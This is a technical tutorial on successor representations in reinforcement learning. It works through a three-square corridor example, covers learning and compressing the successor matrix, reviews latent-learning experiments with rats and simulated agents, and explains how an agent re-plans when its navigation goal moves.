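# Successor representations and re-planning when a navigation goal moves

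## Values, policies and the problem of a moved goal

The successor representation is a method for estimating how good it is to be in each place in an environment. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards which actions to take, and also appears in theories of how animals navigate. An agent that uses it keeps a table, called the successor matrix, of how often it expects to visit each place from each other place, and a separate list of the rewards at those places. It combines the two to compute the value of each place. If food moves to a different room, the layout of the building stays the same, so in principle the agent only needs to correct the list.

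Whether the agent then heads for the right room depends on the kind of change and on how the agent behaved while it built the table. Explaining why requires some standard terms from the field.

### States, rewards and values

An agent is anything that makes decisions, such as a robot, a program or a simulated rat. At each moment it is in some state, which in a maze is usually the square it occupies. It takes an action, such as a step to the left, which leads to a next state. P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and it can be as simple as choosing at random. π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

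The goal is specified only through the reward, a number r(s) that the agent receives in each state s. Sutton and Barto (2018) say in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that the reward should express what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. For a maze, the obvious choice is therefore a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

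An exercise in the same book shows why later rewards have to count for less than earlier ones. A designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 the rest of the time, and adds up the rewards without allowing for delay. The robot doesn't improve, because an escape in ten steps and an escape in ten thousand both score 1. One remedy is a discount factor, gamma (γ), a number from 0 to just under 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If gamma is 0.5, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.125 now. Discounting also keeps the sums finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when gamma is 0.5.

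The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows that policy. Authors differ in their bookkeeping about where the sum begins. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, count the reward of the present moment as the first term, with no discount, and that is the convenient choice when a reward belongs to the square the agent is on. The values then obey the Bellman equation:

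V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The value of a state is the reward there plus gamma times the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. There is one such equation for every state, and for a given policy only one set of values satisfies them all.

An action value, Q(s,a), is the same discounted sum when the agent takes action a now and follows the policy from then on. The greedy action is the one with the highest current value estimate. An agent that has the correct action values for the best policy can reach the goal without planning ahead, by taking the greedy action at each square.

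### A corridor of three squares

A very small example is enough to show what goes wrong when a goal moves. Take a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. There are two actions, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Gamma is 0.5, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each moment it spends on the goal square. At first the goal is on square 3. If the agent always acts for the best, its action values follow the rule

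Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ × (the best action value at the next square)

The values are easiest to calculate by starting from the goal, square 3. There the agent can push right against the wall forever and collect 1 at every moment, for a discounted total of 2. Square 2 is one step away, so its value is half that, 1. Square 1 is one step further, so its value is 0.5. The same rule gives the values of wrong moves. A step left from square 2 leads to square 1, so its value is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

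These are the values under the best policy, and they change with the policy. An agent that chooses each move by coin toss keeps leaving the goal, so the Bellman equation gives values of only about 0.13, 0.4 and 1.47 for the three squares in order.

Now move the goal to square 1. The table shows the action values of the best policy before and after.

| Square | Action | Goal on square 3 | Goal on square 1 |
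|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.25 | 2 |
| 1 | right | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | left | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | left | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | right | 2 | 0.25 |

All six values have changed, and the greedy action has reversed on every square, even though each move still leads to the same square as before. If an agent had stored only the first column of values, all six would now be wrong, and it could correct them only by moving through the corridor again. How easily an agent can adjust to a moved goal therefore depends heavily on what it stores.

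### How an agent comes by its values

Temporal-difference learning updates a prediction towards what the agent has just observed plus the discounted prediction at the next state. After a step from s to s′, the agent changes its estimate by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a learning rate, a number that sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. Sutton and Barto compare it to a drive home from work. The driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, but after 25 is still stuck in traffic and thinks it will take another 25. There is no need to reach the front door before learning something, because the first guess can move towards 50 minutes at once. The idea is an old one: Sutton traced its earliest well-known use to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which corrected its evaluation of one position by comparing it with the evaluation of the next. For a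 fixed policy the estimates converge on the true values, given a suitable schedule of learning rates. They may take their time about it. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts with every estimate at 0 and walks right from square 1, over and over. On the first trip only the estimate for square 3 rises, because only there does the agent meet a reward. On the second trip square 2 gains something, and on the third trip square 1 does.

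Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the same idea to actions:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Taking this maximum makes the estimates approach the action values of the best policy even if the agent follows a different policy, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. The agent needs no map or record of where its actions lead, and to choose an action it only has to compare a few stored numbers. But each stored number combines how far away the goal is with how much it is worth. The 0.5 for stepping right from square 1 could come from a reward of 1 per moment two steps away or from half that reward one step away.

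Model-based planning keeps transitions and rewards separate. The agent learns a model, made up of the one-step transitions P(s′|s,a) and the rewards r(s), and computes values from it when it has to decide. One way is to set every value to 0 and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, using the best action instead of the policy's average. In the corridor with its goal on square 3, the first pass gives values of 0, 0 and 1, the second 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the third 0.25, 0.75 and 1.75. Further passes bring the values closer to 0.5, 1 and 2. When the goal moves, the agent changes two entries in its list of rewards and runs the passes again, without taking a step in the corridor. This is a small calculation for three squares, but Russek and colleagues note that an exact calculation over all the possible futures of a complex task may require too much computation to be practical, and they assume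 that brains store some of the answers in advance.

Sutton's Dyna architecture combines these methods. It runs Q-learning on real steps, stores the transitions it has seen, and uses them to update the same action values between real steps. In a 47-square maze that Sutton and Barto describe, plain Q-learning took about 25 trips to approach the best performance. With five extra updates per real step, the agent needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed three.

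The successor representation falls between these methods. Like temporal-difference learning, it stores long-run predictions, but of visits to states rather than of reward. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers it in the chapter on model-based methods, under predictive representations that go beyond one-step models.

### Tolman's mazes

Psychologists were arguing about moved goals well before this mathematics existed. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant view was that animals learn connections between stimuli and responses, and that rewards strengthen these connections. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recall its proponents' favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. On this view, a rat should learn little in a maze without food.

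In 1929 Hugh Blodgett reported that rats learn a maze even without a reward. One group of rats found food in the goal box from the start, while another found it only in a later stage of the experiment. The second group did not seem to be learning much before the food appeared, but rapidly caught up with the first after discovering it. Blodgett called their unrewarded learning "latent learning". Edward Tolman, the psychologist most closely associated with such experiments, concluded that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze, which they could use once they had a goal.

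A second kind of experiment kept the food in place and blocked the way to it. Tolman and Charles Honzik built a maze with three alleys of different lengths from the start to the food. The shortest and middle alleys joined before they reached the food, so a block beyond the junction closed both. The experiment tested whether a rat that ran into the block by the short alley would go back and try the middle one, or recognize that the middle one was now useless too and take the longest. Tolman and Honzik credited their rats with insight. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) later used the maze to test a model of the rat's prefrontal cortex.

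Tolman's most famous maze is weaker evidence. In the Sunburst experiment of 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths radiating from a central platform. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (about 36%) took the one that pointed to where the food had been, while 9 rats took the next most popular path. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed all 13 published studies with mazes of this type. Rats, monkeys or people took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the 47 experiments. Some of those successes look doubtful, since one involved four blind rats and the participants in the human studies were mostly steering by a visual cue. These results don't count against latent learning, or much against the detour maze, because the Sunburst test requires more. The rats had never been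 on the new paths before the test, so even a rat that remembered every step it had taken would have had to work out the direction of the food by geometry.

The early experimenters had no good way to measure how hard their tasks were. As Dolan and Dayan point out, the experiments came long before dynamic programming, the mathematics behind the Bellman equation. Russek and colleagues built grid versions of the latent learning and detour tasks for simulated agents. Latent learning tests the response to a change in the rewards r(s), and a detour tests the response to a change in the transitions P(s′|s,a). They also stress that model-based planning and learning from stored values differ in kind on these tasks, not just in speed. Once a model-based planner has learned of the change at the spot where it happened, it can choose correctly on its first trial from a distant starting point. An agent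 with only stored values must generally first travel from that starting point to the changed spot, perhaps many times.

### Three kinds of change

For an agent with a successor matrix it pays to divide the reward changes further, which makes three cases in all.

In the mildest case, the rewards change but the old route still passes them and remains the best. If the goal stays on square 3 of the corridor and square 2 gains a reward of 0.5, the values of the three squares change from 0.5, 1 and 2 to 0.75, 1.5 and 2, but the agent should still walk right.

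A reward change can also call for a new route, as when the goal moves from square 3 to square 1. The changed reward can even lie on the old path. Sutton and Barto describe a rat in a maze with two successive turns and four goal boxes. Left and then right leads to a reward of 4, right and then right to a reward of 3, and the other two boxes hold 0 and 2. Someone then puts the rat straight into the box that had held 4, where it finds a reward of 1. On its next run, a rat that relies on stored action values will turn left again, while a rat that plans with a model will turn right at the first junction and collect the 3, although it has never experienced a bad outcome from turning left.

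The third case is a transition change, in which the maze changes but the rewards stay where they are. A new wall between squares 2 and 3 cuts the goal off and reduces the values of squares 1 and 2 to zero. Or a new door might lead from the left end of square 1 directly to square 3, so that a step left from square 1 is worth 1, twice as much as a step right.

Noticing a change is a separate problem from re-planning after it, and a new path is harder to notice than a blocked one. Sutton and Barto show this with the Dyna agent in two more mazes. In one, the short way around a barrier closed after 1,000 steps and a longer one opened on the other side. The agent wandered behind the barrier for some time before finding the new route. In the other, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps while the old path remained usable. The agent never found the shortcut because its model didn't contain one, and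 planning with that model made it less likely to look for one. A variant that received a bonus for trying moves it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut.

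## How the successor matrix is defined and learned

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor matrix. It follows from the definition of value with some rearranging.

### From rewards to visits

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states that an agent occupies at successive moments, starting from s₀ = s. The value of s is then

V(s) = E[w(s₀) + γw(s₁) + γ²w(s₂) + …]

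where E is the average over all the paths that the policy might produce. The reward w(s) is the same number as r(s), written as one entry of a list, the reward vector w.

This sum runs over time steps, but we can also compute it state by state. For each state s′, we discount each of the agent's visits by how late it comes, add up the discounted visits, and multiply the total by the reward there. Adding the results for all states gives the same sum.

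In symbols, let 1[sₜ = s′] be 1 if the agent is in s′ at moment t and 0 otherwise. The reward at moment t is then Σₛ′ 1[sₜ = s′] w(s′), since all the terms but one are zero. Substituting this and exchanging the two sums gives

V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ′ 1[sₜ = s′] w(s′)] = Σₛ′ E[Σₜ γᵗ 1[sₜ = s′]] w(s′)

The exchange is legitimate because discounting keeps the sums finite. The factor in front of w(s′) is an entry of the successor matrix:

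M(s,s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1[sₜ = s′]]

Each entry M(s, s′) of the successor matrix is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s, counting the starting moment as a visit to s. The values of all states are then V = Mw, where w is the vector of rewards at each state.

To compute M, write T(s,s′) for the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step under its policy, which is Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a). Multiplying the matrix T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and Tᵗ gives them for t steps. The average of 1[sₜ = s′] is just the probability of being in s′ at moment t, so

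M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, accounts for the present moment. The series is the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). Multiplying it by I − γT cancels every term after the first, which leaves

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

Equivalently, M = I + γTM. The expected discounted number of visits to s′ is 1 if the agent is already there, or 0 otherwise, plus γ times the average number expected from the next state. This is the Bellman equation with visits in place of rewards, so each column of M is the value function for a reward of 1 on the corresponding square and 0 everywhere else.

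### The corridor by hand

In the corridor of three squares, an agent that tosses a coin for every move has a T with rows (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), since a push against an end wall leaves it where it is. Gamma is again 0.5. Write a, b and c for the discounted visits to square 3 from squares 1, 2 and 3. The recursion gives

a = ¼a + ¼b

b = ¼a + ¼c

c = 1 + ¼b + ¼c

The first equation gives b = 3a, and the second then gives c = 11a. Substituting both into the third gives a = 2/15, so the third column of M is 2/15, 6/15 and 22/15. The corridor is symmetric, so the first column has the same numbers in reverse. The middle column follows from the row sums. The agent is always on some square, so the entries in each row must add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 2.

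| Starting square | Visits to square 1 | Visits to square 2 | Visits to square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22/15 (1.47) | 6/15 (0.40) | 2/15 (0.13) |
| 2 | 6/15 (0.40) | 18/15 (1.20) | 6/15 (0.40) |
| 3 | 2/15 (0.13) | 6/15 (0.40) | 22/15 (1.47) |

This is the random-walk matrix of the corridor. As expected, its third column matches the coin-tossing agent's values for a goal on square 3.

Each row of the matrix describes where the agent will go from one square, and each column describes how strongly each square leads to one particular square. The random-walk matrix is symmetric, so each row equals the matching column. They differ for an agent that always steps right, whose matrix has rows (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Row 2 has a 0 for square 1 because the agent never turns back. Column 2 is (0.5, 1, 0), with a 0 for square 3 because no walk from square 3 leads to square 2.

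Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* that place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, encode a successor matrix. In their model, the activity of all the cells at one moment corresponds to a row of the matrix, and the region where a single cell fires corresponds to a column.

### Actions, and a difference in bookkeeping

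Choosing a move requires a comparison between actions, so the agent needs a row for each action:

M(s,a,s′) = 1[s = s′] + γ Σₛ″ P(s″|s,a) M(s″,s′)

The action value is then Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ M(s,a,s′) w(s′). For a step right from square 2 of the corridor, followed by moves chosen by coin toss, the row is (1, 18, 11)/15. For a step left, it is (11, 18, 1)/15. Their average is row 2 of the table, because each action comes up half the time. An agent that knows where each action leads can compute these rows from the ordinary matrix. Otherwise it has to learn them directly, in a table larger by a factor of the number of actions.

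Formulas in the literature don't all match the ones here, because some papers start counting at the next state. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a long review of the subject, does this and gets M = T(I − γT)⁻¹. Row 1 of the corridor is then (14, 12, 4)/15. It also adds up to 2, so you can't tell from the row sums which convention a program uses. Multiplying the review's matrix by γ and adding I gives the one used here.

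### No reward in the formula, but a policy

The successor matrix is independent of reward in the sense that no reward appears in (I − γT)⁻¹, so an agent can learn the matrix before it has found any reward. Stachenfeld and colleagues point out that such an agent can compute the value of every state as soon as it finds the first reward.

But T depends on the policy, and a reward-seeking agent chooses its policy based on the rewards. Carvalho and colleagues give an example in a grid with one goal. With the same walls and starting square, the expected visits to one of the squares on the way to the goal are 0.16 if the agent moves at random and 0.66 if it takes the shortest path. The entries for squares off that path drop to 0 when the agent takes the shortest path.

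The successor matrix M stays the same when the rewards change, as long as the policy stays the same. If new rewards lead the agent to behave differently, its old matrix predicts visits that will no longer happen, which can send the agent the wrong way.

### Learning a row from a single step

An agent doesn't need to know T to learn M. After a step from s to s′, it can update row s by the rule

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α [1ₛ + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

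where M(s,·) is the whole row and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for state s and 0 for every other state. This is the temporal-difference rule for values with the reward replaced by a visit. The error in brackets is now a list of numbers, one for each state the agent might visit later.

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that it will visit each square only at the present moment. Its learning rate is 0.5, and its first move is from square 1 to square 2. The error is

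(1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.5, 0)

The agent adds half of this to the table, so row 1 becomes (1, 0.25, 0). The agent has learned that square 2 tends to follow square 1. If it goes on to square 3, row 2 becomes (0, 1, 0.25). Row 1 still has a 0 for square 3, although the agent has just walked there from square 1. Row 1 changes to (1, 0.375, 0.0625) only when someone puts the agent back at the start and it steps right again. Predictions spread backwards one step at a time, as they do in ordinary value learning.

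The agent learns M without any reward. An agent that learned values instead, starting with every estimate at 0, would find no error to correct on these walks and would learn nothing. Each column of M is a value function, so the convergence result for temporal-difference learning applies to each column. The table approaches the true M if the policy is fixed and keeps visiting every square, and if the learning rates are suitable.

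Dayan's original purpose was to help agents generalize well, so that what they learn about one place improves their estimates for others, rather than to deal with moving goals. His principle was that two states should have similar representations if they have similar successors. Two squares on either side of a wall are close together on a map, but an agent starting on one will visit quite different places from an agent starting on the other, so their rows in M differ. The version in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* has no discount factor because the walks end at a terminal state, which makes the sum I + T + T² + … finite without one. In that paper's navigation task, the learned representation spread over related places, as intended, and worked well compared with older schemes.

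An earlier experiment shows more directly how unrewarded learning can help. In the 1990 conference paper *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, Dayan had an agent search for a goal on a grid with a barrier. He added units that predicted discounted visits to each location, and fed their output into the part of the agent that learned values and actions. The agent learned to reach the goal significantly faster with these units and 6,000 steps of unrewarded wandering than without them. After 2,000 rewarded iterations, when the agent had nearly perfected its route, the predictions covered only the squares on that route. Dayan called this "a severe limitation".

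### Counting transitions instead

A more obvious way to get M is for the agent to count how often each square has followed each other square, normalize the counts to estimate T, and invert I − γT.

This method learns more from the same experience than the temporal-difference rule does. Suppose the agent steps from square 1 to 2, then to 3, then pushes once against the right-hand wall. The counts describe an agent that always moves right, and inversion immediately gives (1, 0.5, 0.5) for row 1. The temporal-difference rule, with a learning rate of 0.5, has only reached (1, 0.25, 0). It would eventually reach the same answer if the agent kept replaying those three steps.

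Standard methods for inverting a matrix need a number of operations that grows with S³, where S is the number of states, while one temporal-difference update changes only S numbers. For a maze of a few hundred squares the inversion is still trivial, and counting transitions is probably the better choice. Counting also lets the agent compute M for a policy it has never followed, provided it has kept separate counts for each action. But an agent with those counts already has the transition half of a model and could use it for model-based planning. For such an agent, computing M in advance saves time when it has to decide. Carvalho and colleagues similarly describe predictive representations as making certain questions about the future quick to answer while reducing flexibility on others.

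### What the table costs

For S states, the successor matrix has S² entries. The 47-square maze in which Sutton and Barto tested Dyna needs 2,209 entries, compared with 188 action values for Q-learning with four actions. A 100-by-100 grid needs 100 million entries, compared with 40,000 action values. Giving each action in each state its own row would increase the matrix to 400 million entries. Large problems therefore require approximation, such as successor features, which predict a limited number of features instead of visits to every state.

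The second cost is exploration. An agent that knows its goal can ignore parts of a maze that clearly lead nowhere useful, but one that prepares for any goal can't. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much this matters. In their setting, an agent first explores for a number of episodes of H steps each, without rewards. Someone then names a reward function, and the agent must produce a policy whose value is within ε of the best, without taking another step. In the hardest environments with S states and A actions, the number of episodes it needs is at least proportional to

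S²AH²/ε²

If the agent knows the reward function from the start, the corresponding figure is SAH²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states, preparing for every possible reward function can therefore take about 100 times as much exploration.

That factor needs some care, because a moved goal in a maze is a much smaller surprise than an arbitrary new reward function. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, study environments whose transitions may differ from one time step to the next. They prove that the price of being ready for any reward there is S²AH³/ε², which matches the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. But if the reward will come from a known list of moderate length, the leading term falls to SAH³/ε², the same as for a single known reward. A goal that can be on any one square gives a list of only S possibilities.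 So the extra factor of S is the price of preparing for arbitrary combinations of rewards, and an agent that only expects its food to move need not pay it, at least when it wants high accuracy. (For looser accuracy, a second term in the cost of their algorithm, S²AH⁴/ε, becomes important.)

These results apply to every method, so they don't measure how hard it is to learn a successor matrix in particular. Their hard cases also depend on unpredictable transitions. In an ordinary maze, where each action on a given square always leads to the same next square, trying every action once on every square reveals the whole layout. Learning a random-walk matrix is also a smaller task than learning the best policy for every possible reward.

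A random walk can still explore poorly, and Jin and colleagues note that in some environments it takes exponentially long to reach a far corner. Their algorithm sets each state in turn as a goal, learns policies that reach it, and then collects data by picking among those policies at random. An agent that ran the temporal-difference rule on that data would learn a matrix for this mixture of policies. Counting is better here because the agent can use the data to estimate the transitions and then compute the matrix for any policy.

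### Compressing the matrix

Neighbouring squares in a maze usually have similar rows, so much of a successor matrix is redundant, and the agent can use eigenvectors to compress it. An eigenvector of T is a pattern of numbers over the squares that changes only by a factor, its eigenvalue λ, when multiplied by T. M has the same eigenvectors as T, with eigenvalues 1/(1 − γλ). The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues contribute most to M, so the agent can keep those and discard the rest.

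The corridor has three such patterns under the random walk. The first, (1, 1, 1), is the same everywhere. The second, (1, 0, −1), separates left from right, and the third, (1, −2, 1), separates the middle from the ends. Their eigenvalues in M are 2, 1.33 and 0.8. Leaving out the third pattern gives an approximate matrix with rows (1.33, 0.67, 0), (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) and (0, 0.67, 1.33).

This approximation works for some goals and fails for others. With the goal on square 3, the values are 0, 0.67 and 1.33, which still rise towards the goal. With the goal on square 2, all three values are 0.67, so the agent cannot use them to choose a direction. This happens because the discarded pattern was the only one that distinguished the middle from the ends.

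The method saves almost no storage for the three-square corridor, but on the 100 by 100 grid, 50 patterns need about half a million numbers instead of 100 million. The same patterns work for every discount factor, because gamma affects only the eigenvalues. The method suits random walks in mazes with two-way passages, but it can fail for more purposeful behaviour. For example, if the agent always steps right, the corridor's T has fewer than three independent eigenvectors.

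In larger mazes, the leading patterns follow the layout of the rooms. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman computed these patterns for an enclosure of four connected rooms. The first pattern after the uniform one split the enclosure into left and right halves, with a steep change at the doorway, and repeating the procedure within each half separated all four rooms. An agent could use these divisions to pick doorways as subgoals. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the finer patterns are important for representing detail in the values, so dropping them does the least harm when the agent is choosing which room to head for and the most harm near the goal. Dropping them can also help, because the coarse patterns can suppress noise in the predictions.

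### How exploration shapes the matrix

If the matrix depends on the policy, agents that explore the same maze in different ways should learn different matrices and then differ in how fast they find a reward. Experiments with rats are consistent with this prediction. In 1946, rats explored a maze without reward before being trained to find food in it. Rats whose exploration had always ended where the food would later appear learned the maze faster than rats that had been removed from arbitrary places.

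Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated such experiments in an open grid of 10 by 10 squares and in a 14-unit T-maze like Tolman's. Their agents used a separate neural network for each action in place of a table, and replayed stored transitions between steps. The input was either a separate label for each square or an image of the view from it. Each agent ran 50 trials without reward, then 50 with a reward of 5 at the goal. The results are averages over 30 simulations.

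In targeted pre-exposure, each unrewarded trial ended when the agent reached the future goal. In continuous pre-exposure, the agent started its trials from various places and wandered until it reached a time limit, which was 300 steps in the grid. In mistargeted pre-exposure, which Menezes and colleagues ran only in the grid, trials ended at a wrong location. A comparison group had no pre-exposure.

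All the pre-exposed agents learned faster than the comparison group once the reward appeared, and the targeted ones learned fastest. When working from images, the mistargeted agents at first did worse than all the others but soon overtook the comparison group. Rats in a water maze showed much the same pattern in 1982.

Menezes and colleagues also compared the learned predictions with those of an agent that had fully learned the rewarded task. The predictions were more similar after targeted pre-exposure than after continuous pre-exposure, especially near the goal. After mistargeted pre-exposure, the similarity was low around the wrong location. When they multiplied the predictions by the correct reward vector, targeted pre-exposure also gave higher values on squares far from the goal, and in the Tolman maze the best action had the highest value more often.

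It is less clear why stopping at the goal should help, since it wouldn't help an agent that has an exact table and chooses its moves by coin toss. Suppose every walk in the corridor ends at square 3 and the agent stays there. The third column of M changes from (2, 6, 22)/15 to (2, 6, 22)/11. Every entry grows by the same factor, so the agent would rank its moves towards square 3 exactly as before. The advantage in the simulations has to come from incomplete learning, from the networks, or from behaviour that wasn't quite random. Menezes and colleagues suggest that their agents' behaviour wasn't quite random, because their estimates of reward during pre-exposure were close to zero but not exactly zero, which gave them a slight tendency to go to the goal.

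In every condition except continuous pre-exposure, the agents replayed an artificial transition from the goal to itself, to imitate the time that a rat spends shut in the goal box. This transition inflates the predicted visits to the goal. Without it, the agents learned more slowly and less reliably or failed to master the task. Comparing targeted with continuous pre-exposure therefore does not isolate the effect of how the agents explored.

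A neural-network version of Dyna, run with the same settings, did not show these differences between kinds of pre-exposure. Menezes and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect depends on the successor representation and its sensitivity to policy. However, they report that their Dyna agent failed to build a transition model during pre-exposure, so it was a weak stand-in for model-based planning.

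One-way doors, which early experimenters had used to stop rats from turning back, produced the clearest contrast between the two agents. In the Tolman maze, with a limit of 500 steps per trial, neither agent mastered the task without doors at any stage. When the doors were present only during pre-exposure, the successor agent mastered the task about as well as an agent that had no pre-exposure but had doors during rewarded learning. The Dyna agent did not benefit from having doors during pre-exposure.

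## Recomputing values after the goal moves

An agent with a successor matrix M re-plans in four steps. It learns that the goal has moved, corrects its reward vector, multiplies M by that vector to get new values, and takes the greedy action in each state. Every step can go wrong except the third, which is pure arithmetic.

### One goal, one column

Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned the random-walk matrix and is sitting on square 3, the old goal. Its reward vector is w = (0, 0, 1), and Mw gives values of (2, 6, 22)/15 for the three squares. When the goal moves to square 1, the agent changes w to (1, 0, 0), and the values become (22, 6, 2)/15.

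To pick an action, the agent compares w(s) + γV(s′) for the squares s′ it can step to. The first term is the same for every action, so it only needs to compare the values of those squares. From square 3, stepping left leads to a value of 6/15 and pushing against the wall leads to 2/15, so it steps left. From square 2, it compares 22/15 with 2/15 and steps left again. It reaches the new goal in two moves, the shortest route, without changing any entry of M.

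Each column of M is already the value function for a reward of 1 on one square, so the agent can skip the multiplication and re-plan by reading column 1 instead of column 3. A reward of 5 would make every value five times as large without changing the greedy actions. If there are several rewards, the agent multiplies each column by its square's reward and adds the results.

An agent that knows the few places where its goal can be could store only the successor matrix's columns for those places. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to model animals that want food at one time and water at another. Its agent learns a separate value function for each type of reward. In a room of 6 by 6 squares with three objects, only one of them valuable at a time, this agent stored 108 numbers, while a successor agent stored 1,296. The two performed about equally well, though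 only the successor agent could have adapted to an unforeseen type of reward.

Both agents adapted rapidly when a different object became the valuable one, but still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues think the retraining was probably needed because the agents had seen too little of the room to learn their tables exactly.

### Erasing the old reward

In the corridor example, the agent corrected two entries of w at once. An agent that learns rewards from experience won't necessarily do that. The simplest learning rule is

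w(s) ← w(s) + α [r − w(s)]

where r is the reward the agent has just received in state s. The rule changes only the entry for the square the agent is on. Suppose someone puts the agent on square 1 until it has learned about the reward there, and then puts it back on square 3. Its reward vector is now (1, 0, 1), and its values are (24, 12, 24)/15. A push against the right-hand wall leads to 24/15 and a step left to 12/15, so the agent stays on square 3, where there is no longer anything to collect. If both ends really held a reward, staying would be the best policy. The mistake is in w, and M is fine.

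Unrewarded moments on square 3 correct the mistake. If x is what remains of the old entry, square 2 is worth (6 + 6x)/15 and square 3 is worth (2 + 22x)/15, so the agent leaves once x falls below ¼. With a learning rate of 0.5, x is exactly ¼ after two unrewarded moments, so the two actions are tied, and the agent leaves after the third. With a learning rate of 0.1, it leaves after 14. In a larger maze, an old entry can also lead the agent back to the old goal from some distance away. An agent that knows there is only one goal at a time could set all other entries to zero as soon as it finds the new goal, but the rule above doesn't use that knowledge.

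Russek and colleagues use a different rule in their simulations. It adjusts w to make the values right, instead of matching each entry to the reward on its square:

w(i) ← w(i) + α δ M(s,i), where δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error δ is the ordinary temporal-difference error, and the rule spreads it over all the squares the agent expects to visit from s. This is useful because w can compensate for errors in a partly learned matrix. Russek and colleagues report an advantage for this rule in a task where the agent could not explore before the reward appeared.

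The drawback is that the entries of w stop estimating the reward on each square. Suppose the agent pushes against the right-hand wall with w = (0, 0, 1), and for the first time no reward comes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the simple rule gives (0, 0, 0.5). The temporal-difference rule gives about (−0.05, −0.15, 0.46), which lowers the entries for two squares the agent hasn't visited, including the new goal.

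### Announced and unannounced moves

When a goal move is announced, the agent receives the new reward vector, so an experiment measures only how well the agent finds the route. Without an announcement, the agent also has to search for the new goal after finding the old one empty.

The agent cannot use M to decide where to search for the new reward, because M contains no information about rewards. After the agent has erased the old reward and before it has found the new one, w is (0, 0, 0), so multiplying any matrix by w gives zeros and all actions have the same value. Model-based planning with a perfect map of the maze has the same problem.

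The successor matrix can help the agent reach the places it wants to check. Suppose the agent is on square 3 and gives a bonus of 0.1 to each square it hasn't checked since the reward disappeared. Then w = (0.1, 0.1, 0), and the values are about 0.19, 0.16 and 0.05, so it steps left. It finds nothing on square 2 and sets that square's bonus to zero. The values become about 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and the agent continues to square 1.

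Madarasz (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, ran two experiments with moving goals. In the first, the start and goal of a walled maze changed every 20 trials, and the agents received the new reward function each time. Madarasz's agent, which keeps several successor matrices and chooses among them, did best when it made no random moves. In the second experiment, the agents had to discover each change themselves, and they needed high rates of random exploration to do well. Exploration bonuses helped Madarasz's agent find new goals faster. The second maze also contained puddles that gave the agent a penalty of 1 each time it entered one, which may explain part of the difference in how much random exploration helped.

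### What greedy actions guarantee

The values in a column of M are calculated under the stored policy. In the corridor, they predict how much reward the agent would collect if it kept choosing its moves by coin toss, which it will not do. Millidge (2021) points out in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* that the best policy changes along with the reward, and that the new policy can't be straightforwardly read from the successor matrix alone.

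The policy improvement theorem gives a partial answer. It guarantees that an agent that acts greedily on the exact values of a policy does at least as well as that policy from every state. V(s) is an average of the action values in s, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The agent therefore loses nothing by taking the greedy action once and then returning to the stored policy. The same argument applies on every later square.

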